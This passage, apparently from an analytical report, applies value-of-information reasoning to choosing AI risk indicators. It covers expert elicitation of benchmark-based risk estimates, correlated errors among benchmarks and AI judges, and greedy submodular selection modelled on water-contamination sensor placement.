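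In the invented case, suppose one official gives the hazard a 10% chance and another gives it 40%, and both accept that the test sounds an alarm 80% of the time when the hazard is present and 10% of the time when it is absent. After an alarm, their estimates would rise to 47% and 84%. Without one, they would fall to 2.4% and 13%. By this measure, the test removes about 42% of their disagreement about the hazard, but it removes all of their disagreement about whether to buy the precaution. Today only the second official would buy it, whereas both would buy it after an alarm and both would wait if there were none.

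### From benchmark scores to risk factors

A forecaster who estimates the probability of human extinction given one event is making many judgments at once. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) instead breaks a harm, such as a cyberattack, into risk factors: how many people attempt it, how often each person tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. It estimates these factors first for a world without AI help.

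They then match each factor with a key risk indicator, a measurement of AI systems that serves as indirect evidence about the factor. In practice this is a benchmark, which must be relevant to the factor, accepted by other researchers, and not yet saturated. The experts estimate what the risk factor would be if attackers had a model that could reliably solve a particular task but nothing harder. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve that converts benchmark results into estimates of the risk factor. The experts also give a range and their confidence in it, then discuss and revise their answers. A simulation combines all the factors into a range of possible annual losses.

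*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a single step, in which criminals develop malware and install it on a large company's systems. The team gave the experts a success rate of 25% without AI. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that had saturated Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. Only seven experts answered every question, and the team excluded two people who had misunderstood the task.

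Suppose the official's hazard is an attack of this kind, with a 10% chance without AI that rises in proportion to the success rate of the malware step. A model that saturates Cybench would then raise the probability to between 16% and 26%. The official's threshold of 20% falls inside that range, so whether the official acts on the score could depend on the experts' uncertainty about what it means. A study that narrows the range might be worth more than another benchmark. A funder who wants to value the benchmark in advance also needs a separate forecast of how likely each score is.

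Murray and colleagues recommend spending on the experiments with the highest value of information. To find them, they propose looking for the factors that contribute most to uncertainty about total risk, or on which experts disagree in ways that matter most. This is a sensible way to make a shortlist, but like entropy, it doesn't measure whether an experiment's result could change the decision.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the full method to nine types of attack. For one ransomware scenario, the team planned to ask each expert for 50 estimates in each of two rounds, which would take weeks or months. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. To cover the other scenarios, the team had a language model play five security specialists. Its probability estimates were close to the human ones,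 but it often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attacks, and its ranges were narrower. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

A funder can still use the exercise to find where indicators are missing. The team had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving attackers access), so it had to estimate the effects of social engineering from hacking tests.

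### Checking forecasts against results

The questions in the conditional trees start to resolve in 2030, so the forecasts can't yet be compared with events. The eight-week laboratory trial described earlier offers a quicker check. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of participants with only the internet would complete the core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

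A virologist who expected AI to have a large effect would have misjudged the trial's likely result, and therefore its value.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which would change a decision only for someone whose threshold for acting lies between those two figures. A different result could affect more people's decisions, because the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

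The forecasters had expected a 27% success rate with AI in the first trial, well above the actual result. Their median forecast for a repeat in 2026 with newer models was 7%, close to that first result. Taken at face value, the new forecast gives little reason to pay for the repeat, but the group's earlier error is a reason to doubt it.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports on a panel of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, much larger than the conditional-tree panel. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The conditional-tree panel expected a smaller increase from a fivefold effect in a real laboratory. The comparison is loose because the panels and conditions differed,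 but a funder should at least ask whether experts read too much into strong results on written tests.

Language models could make the process cheaper. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that writes forecasting questions and resolves them. An estimated 3.9% of its questions were cancelled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Stronger models predicted the answers better, which suggests that the questions test forecasting skill. But a question can test that skill and still provide little information about a larger risk, and the paper leaves the study of what makes a question informative to future work.

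Models might also do some of the rating. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on one of Anthropic's Claude models came 33rd out of 1,130 in a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026. Success in a tournament that lasts a few months is only weak evidence of good judgment about rare disasters decades away. A funder who uses models to screen questions should compare some of their ratings with those of the people they replace. In the conditional-trees study, the team asked colleagues who knew the experts' views well to stand in for them at the screening stage. For the 2030 questions, the stand-ins' rankings were strongly negatively correlated with the experts' own. The question the experts ranked second, about AI systems buying goods by themselves, was one the team had picked at random from the lower half of the list.

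## What a second measurement adds

How much a second measurement of a danger adds depends largely on whether it has the same flaws as the first. If two laboratories test a model with the same flawed questions, they will probably reach the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

### The effective number of measurements

Suppose a funder averages *n* equally good measurements of the same quantity. Each has an error, which is the gap between the measured value and the true one. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two measurements, so that *r* is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each error has a variance of σ², the error of the average has a variance of σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. With unrelated errors, the average of *m* measurements would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent measurements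 the funder really has:

Effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

| Measurements | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| Limit | None | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

When the correlation *r* between measurements is positive, the effective number of independent measurements never exceeds 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.5, five measurements are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more never brings that figure to 2.

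The result comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which focuses on normally distributed errors. They call the upper limits on precision "remarkably low" and note that even infinitely many dependent sources can be worth considerably less than perfect information. In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), Morrison and Schmittlein call the answer surprising because one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

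Human experts tend to agree with each other. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Experts often have similar training and work from the same data. If the errors of AI specialists had a correlation of 0.8, a survey of ten would be worth 1.22 independent opinions and a survey of 100 would be worth 1.25. The money for the other 90 would be better spent on a few people who think differently, even if they were individually less accurate. Broomell and Budescu describe earlier work by Hogarth that similarly found new experts more valuable if they lower the average correlation within the group.

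A second measurement can add nothing when it is less precise than the first and their errors are correlated. Suppose a careful study has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and a rougher study has one of 2. In the best weighted average of the two, the weight on the rougher study is proportional to 1 − 2*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the errors. This weight falls to zero when the correlation is 0.5, the ratio of the two standard deviations. At that correlation, a funder who took a simple average would do worse than one who ignored the rougher study, because the variance of the error would rise from 1 to 1.75.

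Above a correlation of 0.5, the rougher study becomes useful again, but with a negative weight. It helps mainly by indicating the probable direction of the careful study's error. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 4/3 and −1/3, which reduce the variance to 0.8. But this works only if the funder knows the correlation well. If it is really 0.5, the same weights raise the variance to 1.33.

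### A second test in the running example

In the invented case, the test with 80% sensitivity and 10% false alarms is worth $4.6 million. Suppose the official can add a second test that is just as accurate and makes its errors independently. In 1,000 situations, the two tests would give these results:

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent | Probability of hazard | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
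| Both raise an alarm | 64 | 9 | 88% | Take the precaution |
| Only one raises an alarm | 32 | 162 | 16% | Wait |
| Neither raises an alarm | 4 | 729 | 0.5% | Wait |

The official should now act only when both tests raise an alarm. This reduces the average cost of precautions from $3.4 million to about $1.5 million, because nearly all the false alarms disappear. But the official also misses more real hazards, and the average cost of missed hazards rises from $2 million to $3.6 million. The second test adds $340,000, about 7% of what the first is worth. A second test that always gives the same reading as the first adds nothing. If the two tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second test adds half of $340,000, or $170,000.

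At $1 million per test, buying both in advance makes no sense. But the official needs the second test only if the first raises an alarm, because a single alarm isn't enough to act on. The first test raises an alarm 17% of the time, so buying the second only after an alarm costs $170,000 on average and still adds the full $340,000. A confirmatory test that isn't worth buying routinely can therefore be worth buying after an alarm, if there is enough time before the decision.

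### Duplication as insurance

So far, both tests have always been available. In practice, an indicator can disappear when a budget is cut, a developer withdraws access or an agency stops publishing, as CAISSI did with its reports on the safety of particular systems. Suppose each test is unavailable 30% of the time, independently of the other, and the official can see when a result is missing. A single test is then worth 70% of $4.6 million, or $3.22 million. The next table shows how much a second test adds.

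| Second indicator | Both always available | Each unavailable 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 0 | $0.97 million |
| Equally accurate, with independent errors | $0.34 million | $1.13 million |

A perfect copy of the first test raises the official's chance of having at least one reading from 70% to 91%. That is its only benefit, because it repeats any mistake the first test makes. An independent test raises the chance by the same amount and also reduces noise when both tests are available, but the noise reduction accounts for only about $170,000 of its $1.13 million value.

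A funder who duplicates a measurement to reduce noise should pay for different questions, methods or participants. A funder who wants insurance against losing the first measurement can use the same questions but needs a different organisation, source of money and route of access to the models. If one budget cut would end both indicators, a perfect copy again adds nothing, and an independent test adds only $240,000.

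The official must also be able to tell a missing reading from a reassuring one. If a broken indicator looks the same as a silent one, the independent test adds $0.80 million instead of $1.13 million. The perfect copy still adds $0.97 million and becomes the better purchase, because when two identical tests disagree, the silent one must have failed.

### Substitutes and complements

Two indicators are substitutes if having one lowers the marginal value of the other, and complements if having one raises it. The pair of 80% and 10% tests are substitutes because each is worth $4.6 million alone but only $340,000 once the official has the other.

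The weak indicator, with 50% sensitivity and a 25% false alarm rate, is worth nothing on its own, so a funder who valued two of them one at a time would reject both. If their errors are independent, however, the pair is worth $875,000, because when both raise an alarm the probability of the hazard is 31%, which is above the official's threshold.

The gain depends heavily on the errors being independent, and in this example it disappears once their correlation reaches about 0.64. The weak indicator also adds nothing to the $4.6 million test, because the official would make the same choice whatever it showed.

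Whether two indicators are substitutes depends on the decision and the prior as well as on the indicators. At a prior of 20%, one weak indicator is worth $4 million and a second adds $1 million, so the two that were complements at 10% are now substitutes. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) therefore defines the terms for a particular decision. Its example is a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer and a cloudy sky are substitutes, since each adds less information once the other is known. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and neither number alone shows whether they are.

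*When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) uses a much stricter definition, under which two signals must be complements, or substitutes, in every possible decision. Such a guarantee would be ideal for a funder whose results go to many unknown users. But Chen and Waggoner asked whether any nontrivial signals are substitutes in every decision, and their answer was largely no, so a funder can rarely call an indicator redundant without knowing who will use it.

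In the extreme case of complements, two sources that are worthless alone settle a question together. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example in which two experts each see a different fair coin toss, and the question is whether the results differ. Either expert alone can only give a probability of 50%, but together they know the answer.

A milder version arises when a hazard has several necessary conditions. In the earlier example, the hazard requires both a capable model (a 40% chance) and somebody who would misuse it (a 25% chance). A perfect capability test is worth $2 million, and perfect intelligence about whether anyone would misuse the model is worth $5 million. Having both is worth $8 million, $1 million more than the sum, because the official can skip the precaution whenever either condition is missing. An institute that already has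 good information about attackers should therefore be willing to pay more for capability tests.

### Crossing a decision boundary

Substitution occurs when one source lowers the value of another. Shah and colleagues prove that this can happen only if at least one of the first source's results would move the decision-maker across a decision boundary, a point at which the best choice changes. The 20% threshold in the invented case is one such boundary.

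If no result from source A would change the choice, A is worth nothing alone. A and B together are worth at least as much as B alone, because the decision-maker can ignore A. Adding B therefore helps at least as much when the decision-maker already has A as when they don't.

Crossing a boundary makes substitution possible but not certain. The paper illustrates this with three possible states of the world. They could represent threat 1, threat 2 and no threat, with one action suited to each:

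| Payoff | Threat 1 | Threat 2 | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Source A gives a warning 75% of the time if threat 1 is present and 25% of the time otherwise. Source B does the same for threat 2. Everything about the sources and payoffs stays fixed, and only the prior changes:

| Prior for threat 1, threat 2 and no threat | Value of A alone | Value of B alone | Value of B after A |
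|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, 18%, 73% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 25%, 17%, 58% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 42%, 42%, 17% | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.09 |

With the first prior, action 3 remains best whatever the result of A. But if A gives no warning, threat 1 becomes less likely, and the main remaining possibilities are threat 2 and no threat. B distinguishes well between these, so its value rises by a quarter.

With a prior of 25% for threat 1, a warning from A switches the choice from action 3 to action 1, and a warning from B switches it from action 3 to action 2. The warnings move the decision across different boundaries, and having A more than doubles the value of B.

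When the two threats are each 42% likely, both sources help with the same choice, between action 1 and action 2. Once A has largely settled that choice, B loses 96% of its value.

The example suggests that sources are substitutes when they cross the same boundary and complements when they cross different ones, but Shah and colleagues have not proved this as a precise rule. Their result also depends on a limited number of distinct actions. An official who can adjust a precaution continuously would respond at least slightly to nearly every result, so almost any source could reduce the value of another.

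The theorem is most useful to a funder for checking claims that measurements are redundant. Two cyber tests may be redundant for deciding whether to release a model, but one may still help a power company decide how quickly to replace its software. The theorem doesn't justify paying for every indicator that has no value alone, since it guarantees only that such an indicator won't reduce the value of the others. The funder still has to find another indicator that makes it useful and calculate what the pair is worth.

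### Correlation among AI benchmarks

AI models that score well on one benchmark often score well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. In it, 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning or effort settings) had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and a single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models, but its data also came from Artificial Analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

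In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied 4,576 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models on six benchmarks. They estimate that the six scores contain fewer than two independent dimensions. Scores on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, had a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro barely changed the estimated number of dimensions, while removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it the most.

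Other sets of benchmarks overlap less. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.49 among twelve benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the coding test HumanEval correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, although some correlations in that study rest on as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis in which most of the variation is explained by two dimensions, one that roughly matches general capability and another that separates out models strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

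The *r* in the formula for the effective number is the correlation between errors, whereas Zhu's 0.79 is the correlation between scores. Putting 0.79 into the formula would make the twelve benchmarks worth 1.24 measurements, which could be too low, because scores are also correlated when the benchmarks accurately measure the same capability. Suppose each benchmark has a correlation of 0.89 with the capability that the funder wants to measure, and all the errors are independent. Any two benchmarks would then have a correlation of 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.79, and averaging all twelve would raise the correlation with the capability from 0.89 to 0.99.

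Shared errors could produce the same 0.79. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists several ways benchmarks mislead, including wrong answer keys and models that have seen the questions in training. If developers trained their models on material resembling all twelve benchmarks, every score could rise without a matching rise in practical ability. The correlations between scores cannot show which explanation is right.

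Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are compared. A group that includes old and new models, or small and large ones, will show high correlations because the newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no real reduction. Kearns found that the dominant factor in Open LLM Leaderboard results appears to be a proxy for model size. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

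Selecting models can even change the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks. Across all of Sha and Zhao's models, the correlation between MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, was about 0.5, but among 188 selected models it was −0.64. An institute that tests only a few leading systems should not use correlations among thousands of assorted models to decide which tests to drop.

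Zhu also tested how well the other benchmarks could predict scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. A single overall index explained 77% of the variation in these scores, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The improvement is small and reversed with some prediction methods, but it suggests that a single number may leave out useful information.

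Even if two benchmarks produce nearly identical rankings, one can replace the other if it is lost, provided that they do not depend on the same organisation. The six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard gave no such protection, because Hugging Face closed the whole leaderboard in 2025.

### Measuring shared errors

To find out whether errors are correlated, researchers must compare the measurements with answers they trust. For dangerous capabilities, this may require a study with human participants. Testing AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' work, is easier because researchers can check their verdicts against human labels.

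Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The formula's limit for any number of similar judges is about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The errors overlapped far more than the difficulty of the questions could explain, though some may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people often disagreed too.

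*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that using judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Three advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each judged about 92% of 400 comparisons correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The errors of three Google models were about as strongly correlated.

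Adding five smaller, less accurate models to a group of six advanced ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But this number does not account for differences in accuracy. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three advanced models from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves.

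## Choosing a set of indicators under a budget

A funder with dozens of candidate indicators can't get far by comparing them two at a time. The problem is to find, among all the sets that the budget can pay for, the one with the greatest joint value:

Maximise *F*(*S*), where the total cost of *S* is no more than the budget

*F*(*S*) is the value of having all the indicators in a set *S*. Adding up the indicators' separate values gives the wrong answer, because some indicators overlap and others are worth more together. Comparing every possible set works only for short lists. A funder choosing 10 indicators from 120 has about 116 trillion sets to compare.

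### Indicators as sensors

Water utilities have the same problem when they install sensors to detect contamination. A sensor detects only what flows past it, and a utility with thousands of pipe junctions can afford only a few sensors. Engineers simulate many contamination events, each starting at a different point, and calculate how much harm each would do before a sensor at any given junction detected it. They then look for the set of junctions that minimizes the average harm. *SPOT* (Hart, Berry and colleagues) describes a software toolkit that Sandia National Laboratories and the US Environmental Protection Agency developed with academic partners to do this.

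For an AI funder, a "location" is a combination of a capability domain, a developer and a level of difficulty. For example, a hard hacking test on one company's models is one location. Five domains, six developers and four levels of difficulty would give the 120 candidates above.

| Water network | AI monitoring |
|---|---|
| Pipe junction | Domain, developer and level of difficulty |
| Contamination event | One developer's models become able to cause a particular harm |
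| Time until a sensor detects it | Time until an indicator reveals it |
| People exposed by then | Losses before anyone responds |

In the simplest version of this model, only the earliest warning counts. If two indicators would both reveal a threat, the slower one adds nothing in that scenario. The value of a set is then:

*F*(*S*) = the sum over all scenarios of [probability × largest saving from any indicator in *S*]

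The comparison is weakest in how the savings are estimated. Water engineers can use a model of the pipes to calculate them, but nobody has a comparable model of how dangerous abilities spread between domains or developers, so a funder has to ask experts which indicators would reveal which threats, and how early.

### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Greedy selection builds the set one indicator at a time:

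1. Start with an empty set.
2. Calculate the marginal value of every indicator that is not yet in the set.
3. Add the indicator with the largest marginal value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has the planned number of indicators.

Choosing 10 indicators from 120 this way takes 1,155 calculations instead of 116 trillion, but the result may not be the best set. In the next example, a funder can afford two of three indicators and wants to cover as many of six capability domains as possible.

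| Indicator | Domains covered | Gain as the first pick | Gain after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | – |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 1 |

The funder picks A first because it covers the most domains of any single indicator, and then B or C, for a total of five domains. The best pair is B and C, which together cover all six.

Greedy selection can't go far wrong here because coverage is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. Indicator C adds three domains to an empty set but only one to a set that already contains A. In general, *F* is submodular if, for every set *S*, every larger set *T* that contains *S*, and every indicator *x* outside *T*:

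*F*(*S* with *x*) − *F*(*S*) ≥ *F*(*T* with *x*) − *F*(*T*)

The earliest-warning formula has this property too. A new indicator helps in a scenario only if it warns earlier than every indicator already in the set, which becomes harder as the set grows.

Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for a given number of indicators if *F* is submodular, adding an indicator never lowers *F*, and all indicators cost the same. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (Alexanderian, 2025) gives a short version of the original proof by Nemhauser and colleagues. Suppose the best set has *k* indicators, and call the difference between its value and the current set's value the gap. Adding all *k* of these indicators to the current set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, their separate marginal values add up to at least the gap, so at least one of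 them would close 1/*k* of it or more. The greedy pick does at least as well as that one. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the gap, and after *k* steps at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

The guarantee is stronger for small sets. *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise* (Crowley and Esnaola, 2024) gives it exactly as 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ, which is 75% for two indicators and 67% for five. In the coverage example, the greedy pair achieves 83% of the best value.

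The funder can also use the proof to check a particular result. The best set of *k* indicators is worth at most the value of the greedy set plus the *k* largest marginal values among the remaining indicators. After A and B, the only indicator left is C, which would add one domain, so no pair can cover more than six. If this limit is only slightly above the value of the greedy set, the funder can stop looking for a better set.

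*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2005) proves that no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee more than 63% of the largest possible reduction in uncertainty, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But 63% is the worst case, and typical results are much better. The paper compares greedy selection with an exact method for choosing the hours at which to read temperature sensors in a building. The exact method reduced uncertainty by several percent more when limited to fewer than about half the hours, and the two methods chose almost the same hours when allowed many.

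### When indicators cost different amounts

When costs differ, picking the indicator with the largest gain per dollar at each step can fail badly. Suppose a funder with $1 million is considering a $50,000 survey that covers one domain and a $1 million testing programme that covers ten others. The survey covers 20 domains per million dollars and the programme covers ten, so the funder buys the survey and can no longer afford the programme. The funder ends up covering one domain instead of ten, and a larger programme would make the failure worse.

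A simple fix is to compare the gain-per-dollar set with the best single indicator the budget can pay for, and buy whichever is worth more. In the example, the funder would buy the programme. This method guarantees at least about 32% of the best value. The gain-per-dollar set and the first indicator that didn't fit would together be worth at least 63% of the best value, so one of the two must be worth at least half of that.

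The standard fix restores the full 63% guarantee. The funder starts from every affordable set of three indicators and fills the remaining budget by repeatedly adding the affordable indicator with the highest gain per dollar. The funder also checks every set of one or two indicators, then keeps the best set found. Krause and Guestrin point out that this takes far more computing, and its running time grows as the fifth power of the number of candidates. For AI indicators this hardly matters, because 30 candidates form only 4,060 sets of three.

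Ignoring costs altogether can lead to a worse selection. Hart and colleagues found the best five sensor locations in a small test network, then supposed that each of them cost two units and every other location cost one. With the same budget of ten units, placing sensors at ten of the other locations reduced the average extent of contamination from 8,479 to 5,207, or by 39%.

All these methods assume that the cost of a set is the sum of its members' costs. This is often false for AI tests because they share equipment. An institute that runs one test on a simulated company network like Zero Energy has to pay for the whole network, but adding a second test may cost little. A funder can handle this by listing the two tests together as an extra candidate with its own price.

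### What water utilities chose to optimise

A utility has to decide what its water sensors are for before placing them. *Risk Aware Optimization of Water Sensor Placement* (2021) lists several goals, which are to reduce the time until detection, reduce the expected number of people affected and increase the likelihood of detecting an event at all. These goals can conflict. A utility that minimises detection time treats a slow warning on a quiet side street as seriously as one on a main that supplies thousands of people, while one that minimises the number of people affected will accept slow detection, or none, where few people live.

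Greedy selection can still work for all three goals. *Sensor placement for fault location identification in water networks* (2015) describes earlier work that measured how much a set of sensors reduces a penalty, such as detection time or the number of people affected. This reduction is submodular, so the guarantee for greedy selection applies.

A water utility with two goals can optimise one and set a limit on the other. When Hart and colleagues chose five sensors to minimise the extent of contamination, the average mass of contaminant consumed was 43,637. When they then minimised the mass consumed while keeping the extent close to its best value, the mass fell by 8% and the extent rose by 4%. An AI funder could do the same with early warning and the number of domains covered, and see how much of one it would have to give up to improve the other.

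Philadelphia used a version of this software to place monitoring stations in a water system that serves 1.6 million people through more than 3,000 miles of pipe. The team aimed to reduce the average number of people exposed, assuming that every starting point for the contamination was equally likely (Philadelphia Water Department, 2013). It rejected a worst-case goal because that would have taken too much computing. The full model of more than 100,000 pipes was still too large for the software, so the team first decided how many stations each district should have and then chose sites within the districts.

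A few stations provided most of the benefit. How quickly the utility responded to an alarm generally mattered more than the number of stations, and with a slow response, even a large set of stations achieved little. An AI funder should therefore compare funding the next indicator on the list with spending the same money on a faster response.

Many of the ideal sites in Philadelphia were impractical, so the team looked for substitutes in two ways. They first took the nearest usable building to each ideal site, then tried running the selection again using only fire stations, police stations, hospitals and the utility's own buildings. The second method did as well or better at every site, and the recommended sites were only slightly less effective than the ideal ones. AI funders face a similar choice when a developer refuses the model access that a test requires. Replacing that test with the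 most similar one available may be a mistake, because losing it can change which of the other indicators are worth having.

A monitoring system can cover most of an area and still miss many events. EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) evaluated 15 stations in Cincinnati's water pipes, which covered 72% of the area and 84% of the population. No real contamination occurred during the evaluation, so EPA simulated 2,015 events. Only 737 of them, or 37%, reached a station at a concentration that its sensors might detect, and the system raised an alarm in 643 of those. The median time to detection was 10.8 hours. Most of the events that never reached a station stayed in isolated parts of the network and did limited harm, so the 37% figure makes the system look worse than it was. But a set of AI benchmarks that includes every capability domain could likewise miss many scenarios within those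 domains, so a funder should count the scenarios that the tests would detect rather than the domains they cover.

The stations cost $8.2 million over 20 years, including research costs that a later system could avoid. They were part of a larger system that also used customer complaints, health data and security equipment. A companion report in EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) found that the whole system detected 98% of the simulated events, at a cost of $19.0 million. The stations alone had detected 32%. The other sources made up for the stations' gaps because they worked differently. Customers, for example, can complain about water that never passes a station.

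Overlap between the sources was useful too, although a pure coverage goal does not count it. At least three sources raised an alarm in half of the simulated events. In two and a half years of real operation, three sources raised alarms together only once, and those alarms were false. A manager who sees three alarms at once therefore has good reason to take them seriously.

Coverage also leaves out the cost of false alarms. Cincinnati's staff could tolerate them because, by the end of the evaluation, they investigated an alarm in less than 15 minutes on average. In the invented case, an official who acts on a false alarm wastes $20 million. A funder in that position needs to optimise decision value.

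The evidence for these systems comes mainly from simulations. *US Environmental Protection Agency Uses Operations Research to Reduce Contamination Risks* (Murray, Hart and colleagues, 2009) reports that the median estimated reduction in deaths across nine large utilities was 48%. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the simulated attacks resemble real ones.

### Where the guarantee fails

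Decision value is not submodular, because a signal can add more value when combined with another than it does alone. Krause and Guestrin prove this with an example in which someone can label an object as one of two equally likely types or leave it unlabelled. A correct label earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, and no label earns nothing. Two independent signals are each right 75% of the time. With one signal, the expected payoff from labelling is 0.75 − 0.75, or zero, which is no better than leaving the object unlabelled. With both, the person labels the object only when the signals agree, and the expected payoff rises to 9/16 − 3/16, or 3/8.

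The same thing happens in the running example, where two weak indicators, each with 50% sensitivity and a 25% false alarm rate, are worth nothing alone but $875,000 together. Suppose the funder can afford two indicators, and the only other candidate is the one that catches 1% of hazards and goes off in 0.1% of harmless cases. It is worth $62,000 alone, so greedy selection picks it first. Adding a weak indicator then adds no value, because the official would make the same choices without it. Greedy selection therefore ends with a pair worth $62,000, which is 7% of the best value, whereas submodularity would guarantee at least 75%.

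There are weaker guarantees for goals that are only partly submodular. Kohara, Okano and colleagues (2020), in *Sensor placement minimizing the state estimation mean square error*, use one for the average squared error of an estimate. It depends on two numbers between 0 and 1:

Guaranteed share of the best value = (1 − e^(−αγ)) ÷ α

The submodularity ratio, γ, compares the separate gains from a group of sensors with their joint gain. The curvature, α, measures how much a sensor's gain can shrink as the set grows. The formula gives the usual guarantee of 63% when both are 1, and 39% when γ falls to 0.5 and α stays at 1. The two weak indicators add nothing separately but have a positive joint gain, so γ is zero and the formula gives no guarantee.

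The way a funder measures uncertainty can affect whether adding indicators brings diminishing returns. *Sensor Placement for Optimal Kalman Filtering* (Tzoumas, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2015) studies sensors that track a changing system. It proves that returns diminish when uncertainty is measured by the logarithm of the volume of the region that probably contains the true state. This does not hold in general for the average squared error.

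Correlated errors cause a separate problem. Krause and Guestrin show that the expected reduction in uncertainty is submodular if the measurements are independent once the truth is known, and Crowley and Esnaola prove a similar result for normally distributed quantities with independent errors. Alexanderian gives an example with three sensors in which the errors of the second and third have a correlation of 0.5. Adding the second sensor to the first provides 0.66 units of information, but adding it to the first and third provides 0.78, because the third sensor's reading helps show part of the second one's error. A funder therefore cannot assume that the 63% guarantee holds for AI benchmarks with shared errors, even when the goal is to reduce uncertainty.

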